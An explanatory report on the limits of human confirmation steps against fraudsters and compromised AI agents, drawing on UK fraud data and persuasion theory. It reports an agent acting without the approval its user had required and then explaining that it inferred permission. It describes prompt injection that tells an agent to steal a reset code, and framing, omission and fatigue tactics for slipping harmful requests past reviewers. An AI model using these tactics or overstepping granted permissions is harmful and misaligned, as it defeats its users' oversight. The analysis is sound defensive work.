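# Why a single human confirmation is a weak safeguard against persuasive or compromised agents

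## What a final confirmation step is meant to stop

A confirmation step is a pause in which a person must approve or refuse a specific action before a computer system carries it out. For example, a banking app shows a payee and an amount and waits for the customer to tap, or a phone prompts its owner to confirm a login from a new device. AI agents are AI systems that act through tools, for example by sending email, moving money or running commands. Their users may see many confirmation steps in an afternoon. The approver is the person who answers, though some products give that role to a program. The requester is whoever seeks the approval, such as a fraudster on the phone or an AI agent.

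Under this definition, only a request for permission is a confirmation step. An agent that asks which of two dates its user prefers is asking for missing information. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI models should ask before acting, separates that case from one where the action is fully specified and needs only the user's permission.

Designers rely on the pause partly to catch mistakes. A payer may have mistyped an account number, or an agent may have misread a web page or gone beyond what its user asked for. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the confirmations in Google's browser agent as guardrails against model errors and hostile input. The pause also preserves choice where no general rule would suit everyone. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send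 passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would let the agent share the details of a traveller who never wants them shared.

Approval also assigns responsibility, and the law has given that role great weight. In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into instructing Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She claimed that the bank was responsible for the loss, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with the bank in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). Global Legal Post's *Barclays succeeds in major UK Supreme Court bank transfer fraud decision* quotes Lord Leggatt's reasoning that a bank's basic duty is to make the payments its customer instructs. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required UK payment firms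 to reimburse most victims of such frauds, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half, according to its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). The scheme covers only payments into UK accounts, so it would not cover Mrs Philipp's transfers.

When an agent makes a payment, it is again unclear who is responsible for it. Malcolm Dowden, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, will consider whether payments by agents need new rules. A recorded click would probably be strong evidence that the payer consented, so banks and developers have a reason to want the click whether or not it stops any fraud.

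### Authorised payments and two families of fraud

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, distinguishes two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party moves the money without the account holder's authorisation, for instance with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending it. "Push" means that the payer's bank sends the money on the payer's instruction, whereas with a card the merchant collects it. UK Finance's members recorded £576.4 million of APP losses in 2025.

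A person can help a criminal get past a confirmation step and still count as the victim of an unauthorised payment. Criminals talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send them, then use the codes to register a digital wallet or complete an online purchase. UK Finance classes this as unauthorised card fraud because the cardholder never agreed to the purchase. The passcode worked as designed, but the cardholder misunderstood what the code would be used to approve.

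There are two types of APP fraud. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay a genuine party or follow its instructions, but the money goes to an impostor's account. For example, a house buyer might send a deposit to a fraudster's account, believing it is the solicitor's new one. In a malicious-payee scam, the victim pays the intended recipient but is deceived about the purpose, as when the investment fund does not exist or the online lover is a criminal. The PSR's legal definition makes the same distinction between deception about the recipient and deception about the purpose.

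A redirection scam depends on a false belief about who owns an account, which a bank can test by comparing the account holder's name with the name the payer typed. In a malicious-payee scam, every detail on the confirmation screen is correct but the payer has been misled about the purpose of the payment, which a name check cannot detect. UK Finance argues that name checks and warnings may help against redirection, but that people who trust an investment scheme are likely to pay regardless. It represents the firms that have to reimburse victims and is campaigning for technology companies to share the cost, so it has some interest in presenting these losses as hard for banks to prevent.

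### AI agents and how often they ask

A compromised agent serves someone other than its user, because of planted instructions, tampering or its own aims. The most common worry is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, describes an agent searching for a restaurant table for its user. The agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile website.

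Products differ widely in whether they ask a person to approve such an action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents from public documents up to the end of 2025. Three command-line agents for developers required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and five products offered a "watch mode" in which the user supervises critical actions live. Two browser agents gave users no way to be involved once a task had begun. Six business platforms could run agents on a trigger such as a new email, with nobody involved during the task.

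Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents built on the company's models, and estimated that 73 per cent had a human in the loop in some way. The figure is only a rough guide, because having a human in the loop is a looser standard than a confirmation step, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls.

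Current products mix human and automatic approval. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser asks in the chat for confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow all such actions from then on. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes, none of which allows purchases: the user approves each action, Claude reviews its own actions and stops only when needed, or nothing checks them. The second mode is the default in one version of the product, so the approver in that version is usually a program.

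Documentation can overstate how often a person gets to decide. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four prompted the user at least some of the time. But Claude repeatedly created an email draft without asking, even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval". Its log listed the action as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked.

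### Where the fraud victim and the agent's user are alike

A fraud victim using a banking app and a user facing an agent's approval card are in a similar position, because each is asked to approve an action described by a party that wants them to approve it. Evidence about deceived bank customers may therefore help show how an agent's user might go wrong.

Unlike a scammer, whose request is false by definition, an agent may be honest, in the sense that it serves its user and passes on what it finds. Security researchers mostly assume that it is. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems for agents, and all but one were designed on the assumption that the agent and its provider were benign. Many of the designers worried instead that planted text or the agent's own errors would mislead it.

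Agents' requests are also mostly routine. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions were irreversible, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering. Fraud cases can show how a hostile requester gets approval, but not how often an agent's request is hostile. Routine is also a problem in itself, because an approver who has seen a hundred harmless requests has learned to say yes.

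### The builder's invoice and the three levers

Suppose a householder has an agent that can read her email and pay bills from her bank account. Her builder emails an invoice for £4,000, payable to an account ending 2208. Two days later, a fraudster who has broken into the builder's mailbox uses it to send her new bank details, for an account ending 7741. The agent reads both messages, prepares a transfer to the second account and asks her to approve it. UK Finance calls this an invoice and mandate scam, a type of redirection scam, and lists builders among the people criminals impersonate to carry it out.

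A requester may be able to influence the person confirming an action through framing (the reason given for the action), summarising (what is shown and what is left out), and timing (when and how often the question is asked).

| Lever | What the householder sees | Why she might approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pay £4,000 to account 7741. The invoice gave account 2208; an email changed it on Tuesday. | She has noticed nothing wrong, though the warning sign is in front of her. |
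| Framing | The same facts, followed by: the builder has moved banks and needs the money today to order roof timbers. | The change now has an innocent explanation, and delay has a cost. |
| Summarising | Pay the builder's invoice, £4,000. | The new account number does not appear. |
| Timing | The full facts, as the ninth request of the evening, after eight about calendar entries and shopping. | She has stopped reading the requests closely. |

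An honest agent could do all of this too. It might repeat the fraudster's explanation because it was in the email, shorten two messages to one line because users like short messages, and save its questions for the evening to avoid interrupting the householder. A compromised agent could do the same things on purpose, perhaps because hidden text in the email told it to leave out the change. The householder would see the same screen either way, so she cannot tell from the request which kind of agent she has.

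In one respect, the agent's user is in a worse position than the bank's customer. A fraudster on the phone controls the story and the timing of the call, but the bank writes the confirmation screen, and the fraudster has to explain away whatever appears there. An agent that writes its own approval request controls the story, the timing and the screen. This is easier to fix, though, because the agent's developer can decide which software produces the request, whereas a bank can't change what a fraudster says on the phone.

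### Two conditions and two kinds of error

The householder's approval protects her only if she sees the payment the bank will actually make, including its amount and destination, and can judge it using information the requester does not control.

Summarising undermines the first condition, because "pay the builder's invoice" leaves out the fact that the account number has changed. Framing undermines the second, because even if she sees both account numbers, only the email explains why they differ. To check that explanation, she could ring the builder on the number in her signed contract, or look up the account to which she sent the deposit. If she asks the agent whether the email looks genuine, or rings a number that the agent took from the same email, she is still relying on the requester. The bank's name check gives her independent evidence only if she sees the result, and when an agent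 makes the payment, the warning of a mismatch may go to the agent instead.

Bad timing can weaken a confirmation step, since a tired approver may skip the line with the account number and a hurried one may have no time to call anyone to check it. People also pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

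A malicious-payee scam shows why the first condition is not enough. An investor who transfers savings to a fake fund sees the correct name, amount and account, but her information about the fund came from the people who run it.

An approver can make two kinds of error. A false approval is a yes to an action that the approver would have refused if fully informed, such as sending £4,000 to account 7741. An honest investment that later loses money does not count, because the approver would still have agreed to it knowing the facts at the time. A false refusal is the rejection or abandonment of a legitimate action. If the email had been genuine and the householder had refused the payment, the builder would have gone unpaid and the work might have stopped. An agent that blocked every payment to a changed account would prevent this scam, but it would also hold up payments to honest tradesmen who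 had changed banks.

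## Theory: why a careful approver can still say yes

Even if the householder with the builder's invoice reasons perfectly and knows how common fraud is, she will still approve some harmful requests, because refusing a legitimate request also does harm. A requester who controls what she sees can get more harmful requests approved, even if she knows exactly what the requester is doing.

### The approver's decision rule

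Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss from approving a harmful request and B the cost of a false refusal. Approving costs her p × L on average. Refusing costs her (1 − p) × B, because a refusal does damage only when the request was legitimate. So she should approve if

p × L < (1 − p) × B

or, put another way, if p is below B / (L + B). With L at £4,000 and B at £40, to cover a day's delay and an awkward phone call, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, approving costs her £4 on average and refusing costs almost £40. Given only those two options, she should approve every such request unread, and about one approval in 1,000 will be false.

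She can also inspect the request before answering. If a careful look catches half of harmful requests, it saves her 0.5 × 0.001 × £4,000, or £2 per request on average. At £20 an hour, £2 buys six minutes of her time, so comparing the account number with the one on the original invoice is well worth doing. For a £40 purchase with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the same calculation gives a fifth of a penny, or about a third of a second. False alarms reduce the benefit further. If inspecting invoices also led her to refuse 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, those refusals would cost her about as much as the inspections saved.

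Herley (2009) used this kind of arithmetic in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* to defend people who ignore security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. A precaution that takes each user more than 0.98 seconds a day then wastes more time than the attack does. Herley added that banks absorbed most of the direct losses from online fraud, so users had even less reason to make an effort. If the householder's bank would refund all but £100 of her loss, L falls to £100 and her threshold rises from 1 per cent to 29 per cent. Her bank would like her to be much more careful. The argument is weaker for someone who could lose their life savings in one transfer, since a small average loss across many cases would not make theirs easier to bear.

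AI agents ask for approval so often that careful checking becomes even harder to justify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users let their agents act without asking because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. One remedy is to make inspection easier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a decision aid should make a conclusion easier to verify rather than simply assert it.

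The rule also shows how a missing detail can change the decision. Suppose that every invoice fraud involves a new account number, and that 1 per cent of honest builders' invoices do too. Of 100,000 invoices, 100 are frauds and 999 are honest ones with a new number. Once the householder knows that the number has changed, the chance of fraud is 100 in 1,099, or about 9 per cent, which is far above her threshold, so she should refuse or ring the builder. If the summary leaves out the change, her estimate stays at one in 1,000 and she approves.

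Framing can affect B instead. The explanation that the builder has moved banks should not reassure her, because a fraudster would offer it as readily as an honest builder. But if she falsely believes that missing today's order for roof timbers will cost her £500, her threshold rises to 11 per cent. A 9 per cent chance of fraud now falls below it, so applying the rule correctly leads her to approve.

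This analysis assumes that the agent asks the approver before acting. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) formally models repeated dealings between a person and an AI system. In each round, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. Asking and overseeing both reduce the payoff. If the AI acts without asking, the person cannot override it, even if she was willing to oversee. An agent with that choice also affects p, because it decides which of its actions the approver sees.

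### How a requester can design the evidence

A requester doesn't need to persuade anyone when almost every request is harmless, only when the approver would otherwise refuse. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how much persuasion can influence someone who makes no errors of reasoning. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results honestly to a judge.

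The same numbers fit a confirmation step. Take 100 requests, of which 30 are acceptable and 70 harmful. The approver cannot tell them apart, and she minds both kinds of error equally, so she approves only if a request is at least 50 per cent likely to be acceptable. If she hears nothing more, she refuses them all. The requester can change that as follows:

1. The requester announces a rule for marking requests "passed" or "failed", and sticks to it.
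2. Under the rule, all 30 acceptable requests pass.
3. So do 30 of the 70 harmful requests, chosen at random. The other 40 fail.
4. The approver sees that a request has passed. She knows that 60 requests pass and that 30 of those are acceptable, so her confidence is exactly 50 per cent, and she approves.

The approver approves 60 requests, and 30 of them are harmful, even though she knows the rule that decides which requests pass and knows that the requester designed it to win approvals. The requester can't get any more approved, because if 31 harmful requests passed, her confidence that a passed request was safe would drop below 50 per cent and she would refuse everything.

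| What the requester reports | Requests approved | Harmful ones among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The truth about each request | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| "Passed" or "failed", by the designed rule | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| "Passed" every time, to an approver who believes it | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The designed report contains information, since every request marked "failed" is harmful. But the approver makes 70 correct decisions with it, the same number as without the report, so all the benefit goes to the requester.

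More facts do not necessarily help the approver. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a misaligned AI that has the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and tries to get the user to answer yes as often as possible, while the user tries to answer correctly. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best reporting rule leaves the user no more accurate than the base rates would. The AI can obscure each answer separately because one answer gives no clue to another. If the questions are related, some useful information can get through, but it closes at most half the gap between the user's unaided score and a perfect one. A user who would get seven of ten right unaided could reach at most 8.5.

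A designed report can do less harm when the approver needs to be surer before saying yes. The approver in the table accepts even odds, but the householder, with £4,000 at stake against £40, needs to be 99 per cent sure. On the earlier assumptions, about 909 of 1,000 invoices with a changed account number would be honest and 91 fraudulent. The best designed report would get only about nine of those frauds past an approver who needs to be that sure. So this kind of persuasion is most dangerous when refusing seems about as costly as being cheated.

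The result depends on the strong assumption that the requester commits to a known reporting rule and cannot change the findings afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where the law compels disclosure, as it does for American prosecutors, or where researchers register a clinical trial before they run it. A fraudster on the phone has made no such commitment. An AI agent comes closer, because its developer largely settles how it reports before any user sees a request. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that a language model's statements about its own conduct fit this theory well, since developers train models to produce text that people rate highly, and people tend to give high ratings when they believe the model has complied.

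That covers only half of the assumption, because users rarely know the reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a requester without commitment cannot gain more than one with it. Sixty approvals are therefore the most the requester can get from an approver who reasons correctly and understands how the requester decides what to report. If the approver wrongly thinks that only acceptable requests pass, the requester gets every request approved, as the last row of the table shows.

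*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the intermediate case, where the sender follows the announced rule only some of the time and otherwise picks whatever message is most useful. A sometimes compromised agent is similar. Suppose an agent reports truthfully when it is intact, but an attacker controls it in some cases and marks every request "passed". If 30 in 100 requests are acceptable, the approver should keep approving requests that pass until the attacker controls three-sevenths of the cases. At that point, 30 of the 60 requests that pass are harmful, as under the designed rule. If the attacker controls a larger share, she should ignore the agent's reports.

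### When talk tells the approver nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it or hold the sender to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different outcome. In the model, the sender does best to be vague, revealing only the range in which the truth lies. Messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

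In the extreme case, the requester wants approval whether or not the request is acceptable. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who wants the demanding, better-paid job whether or not she has the ability for it. She would claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. An approver likewise learns nothing from "This payment is genuine" if the requester would say it regardless. An approver who understands this ignores the claim and relies on the base rate. If 30 requests in 100 are acceptable, she refuses them all, whereas the same requester got 60 approvals with the designed report.

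If 999 requests in 1,000 are acceptable, a householder who gives the fraudster's assurances no weight and relies on the base rate will still approve the payment. The fraudster doesn't need the householder to believe the email, provided the request looks like the honest ones.

A requester with a fixed motive can still be believable about some things. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is, such as salespeople on commission. The receiver can believe such a sender only if every message the sender might use would leave the sender equally well off. A seller who earns the same on every product can therefore credibly say which one suits the buyer best. By the same logic, a travel agent, human or artificial, that earns the same commission on every booking would be credible about which hotel to book, but not about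 whether the trip is a good idea.

If the payoffs differ, the sender has to give up some precision. In another of their examples, a think tank gains 2 if a lawmaker passes its favourite reform, 1 if the lawmaker passes another and nothing if neither passes. One of the two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. The think tank recommends its favourite whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when it is not. The lawmaker is then exactly 75 per cent sure of the favourite when it is recommended, and follows that recommendation only half the time. Recommending the favourite is therefore worth 1 on average to the think tank, the same as honestly recommending the other reform, so it has no reason to exaggerate further.

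Many misleading approval requests contain no false statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models in which the sender can say anything from models in which the sender may withhold information but not lie. "Pay the builder's invoice, £4,000" would withhold information without lying if the invoice were real and only the bank account had changed. A sceptical approver could treat the missing account number as a bad sign and refuse until she sees it, but only if she knows what the agent could have shown her.

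### Repeated requests

A requester who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a chance a of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a is 30 per cent, this chance is about 66 per cent for three attempts and 97 per cent for ten. So an approver who refuses most bad requests can still be very likely to approve one eventually.

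The 66 per cent figure assumes, for convenience, that the attempts are independent. If 30 per cent of people would always fall for a particular story and the rest never would, telling it three times would still fool only 30 per cent. A requester who changes the story each time would get closer to 66 per cent, and one who also learns from each refusal might exceed it. But a refusal can also put the approver on guard, particularly if she can see that the new request is an old one reworded.

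Fatigue makes an approver more likely to let a dangerous request through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person reviewing 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending fewer meant too many dangerous actions went ahead without review.

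An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40 per cent of the time. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the exact percentages mean little. But it is plausible that each needless question uses up attention the approver may need later, since experiments on repeated warnings have measured declines in attention.

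Asking for confirmation less often helps, but timing also matters. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled how long users take to notice an agent's error, diagnose it, correct it and have the work redone, and placed confirmations where they would save the most time. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. However, the model deals with mistakes, and a hostile agent that could predict the schedule would act between the checks.

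### Two approvers and one account

Adding a second approver helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 30 per cent of harmful requests, and a request needs both approvals. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of harmful requests get through. If they always make the same errors, 30 per cent get through, the same as with one approver. In general, the share is a² + r × a × (1 − a), where a is each person's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 19.5 per cent.

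When approvers read the same account, the correlation moves towards 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that people who start with the same beliefs and see the same public report end up with the same beliefs. In the example of the 100 requests, a second or even a tenth approver who sees only the word "passed" is also exactly 50 per cent confident, and approves the same 60. A stricter second approver would do some good even without new information. If that approver required 60 per cent confidence, the requester could get at most 50 requests through, 20 of them harmful.

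Independent information helps more, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the second approver rings the payee on a known number and catches half of the harmful requests, without ever rejecting an acceptable one. If the requester's rule stays the same, the number of harmful approvals falls from 30 to 15. But a requester who knows about the calls can loosen the rule and pass 60 harmful requests. The calls catch 30 of those, which leaves 60 approvals, half of them harmful, as before. The calls are only certain to reduce the harm if they catch more than four-sevenths of harmful requests, because the requester then runs out of harmful requests to add; if they catch 80 per cent, 14 get through.

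A second approver also adds false refusals. If each person independently rejects 5 per cent of legitimate requests, nearly 10 per cent will be rejected by at least one of them. Asking the householder's husband to read the same approval card would therefore take some time and goodwill and add little protection. It would be much better to ask him to ring the builder on the number in the signed contract.

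### Emotion, trust and outside information

These models treat L and B as fixed amounts that the approver weighs calmly. Someone who believes that a thief is emptying their account, or that a person they love is stranded abroad, may not weigh them at all. The models also assume that the approver knows p. In practice, she has to guess it from past requests, nearly all of them harmless, while a fraudster chooses whom to approach and when. The chance of harm is far higher when a stranger calls claiming to be from the bank than on an ordinary evening.

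With agents, p may be hard to estimate even for someone who reads everything on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Moving a file into a shared folder looks harmless to an approver who doesn't know that an earlier step made the folder public.

A careful approver can also say yes out of habitual trust. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and to question each other's statements less. An approver used to this has little practice at questioning a requester who does lie.

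The theory leaves out some advantages that real approvers have. They learn from near misses, talk to friends and remember things the requester doesn't know about. Even a little outside information can change the decision, because the designed report leaves the approver exactly undecided, so any extra doubt would lead her to refuse. This may be why fraudsters so often tell victims to keep a payment secret.

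In this theory, an approver who reasons correctly never does worse, on average, by listening to the requester than by ignoring him. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded, limited rationality is probably part of the explanation.

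## Fraud statistics: the transfers people approved

UK banks publish unusually detailed records of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which customers approve payments and later report them as fraud. Members of UK Finance recorded £576.4 million of APP losses in 2025, from 519,433 payments in 248,070 cases. Losses were 19 per cent higher than in 2024. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts APP losses for the first half of 2026 at £316 million, up 22 per cent on a year earlier.

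Every one of those payments passed whatever confirmation step the bank had. Customers made 79 per cent of the 2025 payments in a mobile banking app, but they made 5,289 in branches, where staff had a chance to question them.

Fraudulent payments are rare. Before October 2024, according to the PSR, customers of the 14 largest banking groups reported between 30 and 131 scams per million transactions, depending on the bank. Even the highest rate is about one in 7,600, well below the one in 1,000 assumed earlier for the builder's invoice. But the risk depends on who receives the money. Nearly 11 per cent of the transactions that Guavapay, a small payment firm, received from those banks' customers were fraudulent. At that rate the householder should refuse a £4,000 payment, since her threshold was about 1 per cent. She would have no way of knowing the rate, but her bank might.

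### How UK Finance compiles the figures

The 2025 figures come from 35 firms, which use agreed definitions and a common template. UK Finance checks each submission for arithmetical errors and implausible changes before publication. A case means one account, so a person who pays a fraudster from two banks counts as two cases. A case counts only if the customer lost money, and losses include money that was later refunded or recovered. Revolut and Wise are not listed as contributors, so frauds against their customers are probably missing, as are frauds that victims never report.

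UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight scam types. Their losses add up to within £0.2 million of the published total for every year from 2020 to 2025. The row for personal losses under "Impersonation: Other" is wrong for 2020 to 2023, because it repeats the amounts returned to victims. The total row for that scam type is consistent with the rest of the tables, so the calculations below use it.

### Approving the same fraud again

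Dividing payments by cases gives the average number of times that a customer approved a payment in the same fraud.

| Scam type | Payments per case, 2020 | Payments per case, 2025 | Average loss per case, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.3 | 1.5 | £670 |
| Investment | 2.4 | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Romance | 5.7 | 9.7 | £6,200 |
| Advance fee | 1.7 | 3.5 | £2,400 |
| Invoice and mandate | 1.3 | 1.6 | £17,900 |
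| Chief executive (CEO) | 1.4 | 1.3 | £28,400 |
| Bank or police impersonation | 1.9 | 3.2 | £9,200 |
| Other impersonation | 1.7 | 1.7 | £2,000 |
| All APP fraud | 1.6 | 2.1 | £2,300 |

In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum, such as a lottery prize, or puts down a deposit on something that doesn't exist. In CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior manager and tells an employee to make an urgent payment.

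Victims of romance scams approved an average of 9.7 payments, of about £640 each. If each payment had the same chance of being the last, that chance was about 10 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for purchase scams. Some victims must have stopped because they ran out of money or their bank stepped in, so the chance of a victim choosing to stop was presumably lower still. Asking for approval again gives little protection when the approver's mistaken belief carries over from one request to the next.

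A few victims who made dozens of payments could pull up the averages, and UK Finance does not publish the distribution. Later payments may also involve less of a check than the first, because banking apps save the details of past payees. Still, the average for investment scams has risen every year since 2020. UK Finance notes that these scams often start with small payments, which don't look unusual to a bank and make the later, larger ones harder to detect.

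### Redirection falls and malicious payees rise

Four of the eight types are redirection scams: invoice and mandate scams, CEO fraud and the two kinds of impersonation. The other four are malicious-payee scams. Total losses from the two groups have diverged.

| Year | Redirection losses | Malicious-payee losses | Redirection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220.3m | £200.5m | 52% |
| 2021 | £284.2m | £298.8m | 49% |
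| 2022 | £240.5m | £244.6m | 50% |
| 2023 | £198.1m | £261.5m | 43% |
| 2024 | £160.1m | £323.9m | 33% |
| 2025 | £139.3m | £437.2m | 24% |

Redirection losses have halved since 2021, while malicious-payee losses have grown by 46 per cent. Over the same period, redirection cases fell from 60,424 to 26,953 and malicious-payee cases rose from 135,572 to 221,117. Total losses in 2025 were only £7 million below their 2021 peak, so the mix of fraud has changed much more than the amount people lose.

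Invoice and mandate scams like the householder's fell from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. Businesses bore 68 per cent of the 2025 losses, and UK Finance thinks their frequent large payments make a fraudulent one harder to spot.

### Confirmation of Payee

The UK banks' name check, which helps mainly against redirection, is called Confirmation of Payee. It works as follows:

1. The payer sets up a new payee by typing a name, a sort code and an account number, and choosing a personal or business account.
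2. The payer's bank sends those details to the bank that holds the account.
3. The second bank compares the typed name with the account holder's name. It replies that they match, nearly match or do not match, or that it cannot check.
4. The payer's bank displays the result. After a near match it usually shows the real name, and after a mismatch it warns that the money may go to someone else.
5. The payer corrects the details, stops, or goes ahead anyway.

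If the householder types her builder's name with the account ending 7741, the check should report a mismatch, because the account belongs to the fraudster or an accomplice. But the check only tests whether the name and account belong together. If the fraudster's email says that payments now go to "J. Marsh, our bookkeeper", and J. Marsh is the name on the account, she will type that name and see a match.

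Investors in a fake fund will also see a match if the criminals opened the account in the fund's name, and the result may reassure them. The same limit applies to the European Union's version, Verification of Payee, which compares a name with an international account number. Payment firms in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025.

It is hard to tell how much Confirmation of Payee, the name check on transfers, has reduced fraud. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the rollout began with the largest firms in 2019, and extensions in 2023 and 2024 brought coverage to around 99 per cent of Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. A 2025 procurement notice from the Payment Systems Regulator listed the check among the policies for independent review, but Frontier's evaluation left it out of scope.

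The loss figures give only a rough indication. Between 2020 and 2021, invoice and mandate losses fell by 18 per cent while losses to bank and police impersonation rose by 51 per cent. That would fit a name check that helps payers who know whom they mean to pay and does less for those following a caller's instructions. But from 2021 to 2025, losses to bank and police impersonation fell by 60 per cent, and those to invoice fraud by only 27 per cent. The name check is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in redirection since 2021. Some firms also told Frontier that they had since made the check's warnings clearer than the rules required.

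### Other explanations for the fall in redirection

UK Finance attributes much of the drop in bank and police impersonation scams to public campaigns and to messages shown during payment. This is plausible, because one simple lesson, that a bank will never ask a customer to move money to a "safe account", covers most versions of the scam. No equally simple lesson covers investment scams. But UK Finance runs the main campaign, Take Five to Stop Fraud, and its figures don't compare people who saw the campaign with people who missed it.

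Banks have also become better at spotting suspicious payments. When Frontier asked firms what they had done about APP fraud since April 2023, 20 reported more in-house monitoring of payments sent by their customers, about 15 had changed their messages and warnings, and eight had begun pausing some high-risk payments. Firms also put more effort into finding mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. Frontier categorised the written answers itself and calls the results illustrative. These measures may explain part of the later fall, but redirection losses had already dropped by £44 million in 2022.

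Criminals may have switched to methods that pay better. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that contributed to UK Finance's report, found that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025, with sharp increases in purchase, investment and romance scams. BioCatch sells protection against these attacks, but the banks' loss figures moved in the same direction. Better controls could have caused some of the switch, because name checks and warnings may have made impersonation less profitable and given criminals a reason to advertise fake investments instead.

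Data on where scams begin do not clearly separate these explanations. In a subset of cases, the share of losses from scams that began with a phone call or text message fell from 45 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025. This might mean that fewer impersonation calls now succeed, but the share with no known origin rose from 4 to 24 per cent over the same period, enough to account for the whole decline.

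### Who bears the loss after an approval

In Mrs Philipp's case, the customer's instruction determined who bore the loss, but it no longer does for most domestic transfers by consumers. Under a voluntary code that began in 2019, many banks already refunded victims, but they could refuse a customer who had taken too little notice of warnings. Refunds varied widely between banks. The PSR reported that, for payments made before October 2024 in cases closed that year, Nationwide refunded 85 per cent of its customers' losses and Danske Bank 24 per cent.

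The mandatory rule that replaced the code in October 2024 caps refunds at £85,000 per claim and normally gives firms five business days to pay. A firm can deduct an excess of up to £100. Frontier sets out the conditions. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities who paid by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. Besides international payments, it excludes:

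- payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and to accounts the victim controls;
- payments for unlawful purposes;
- civil disputes, for instance over poor work by a genuine builder.

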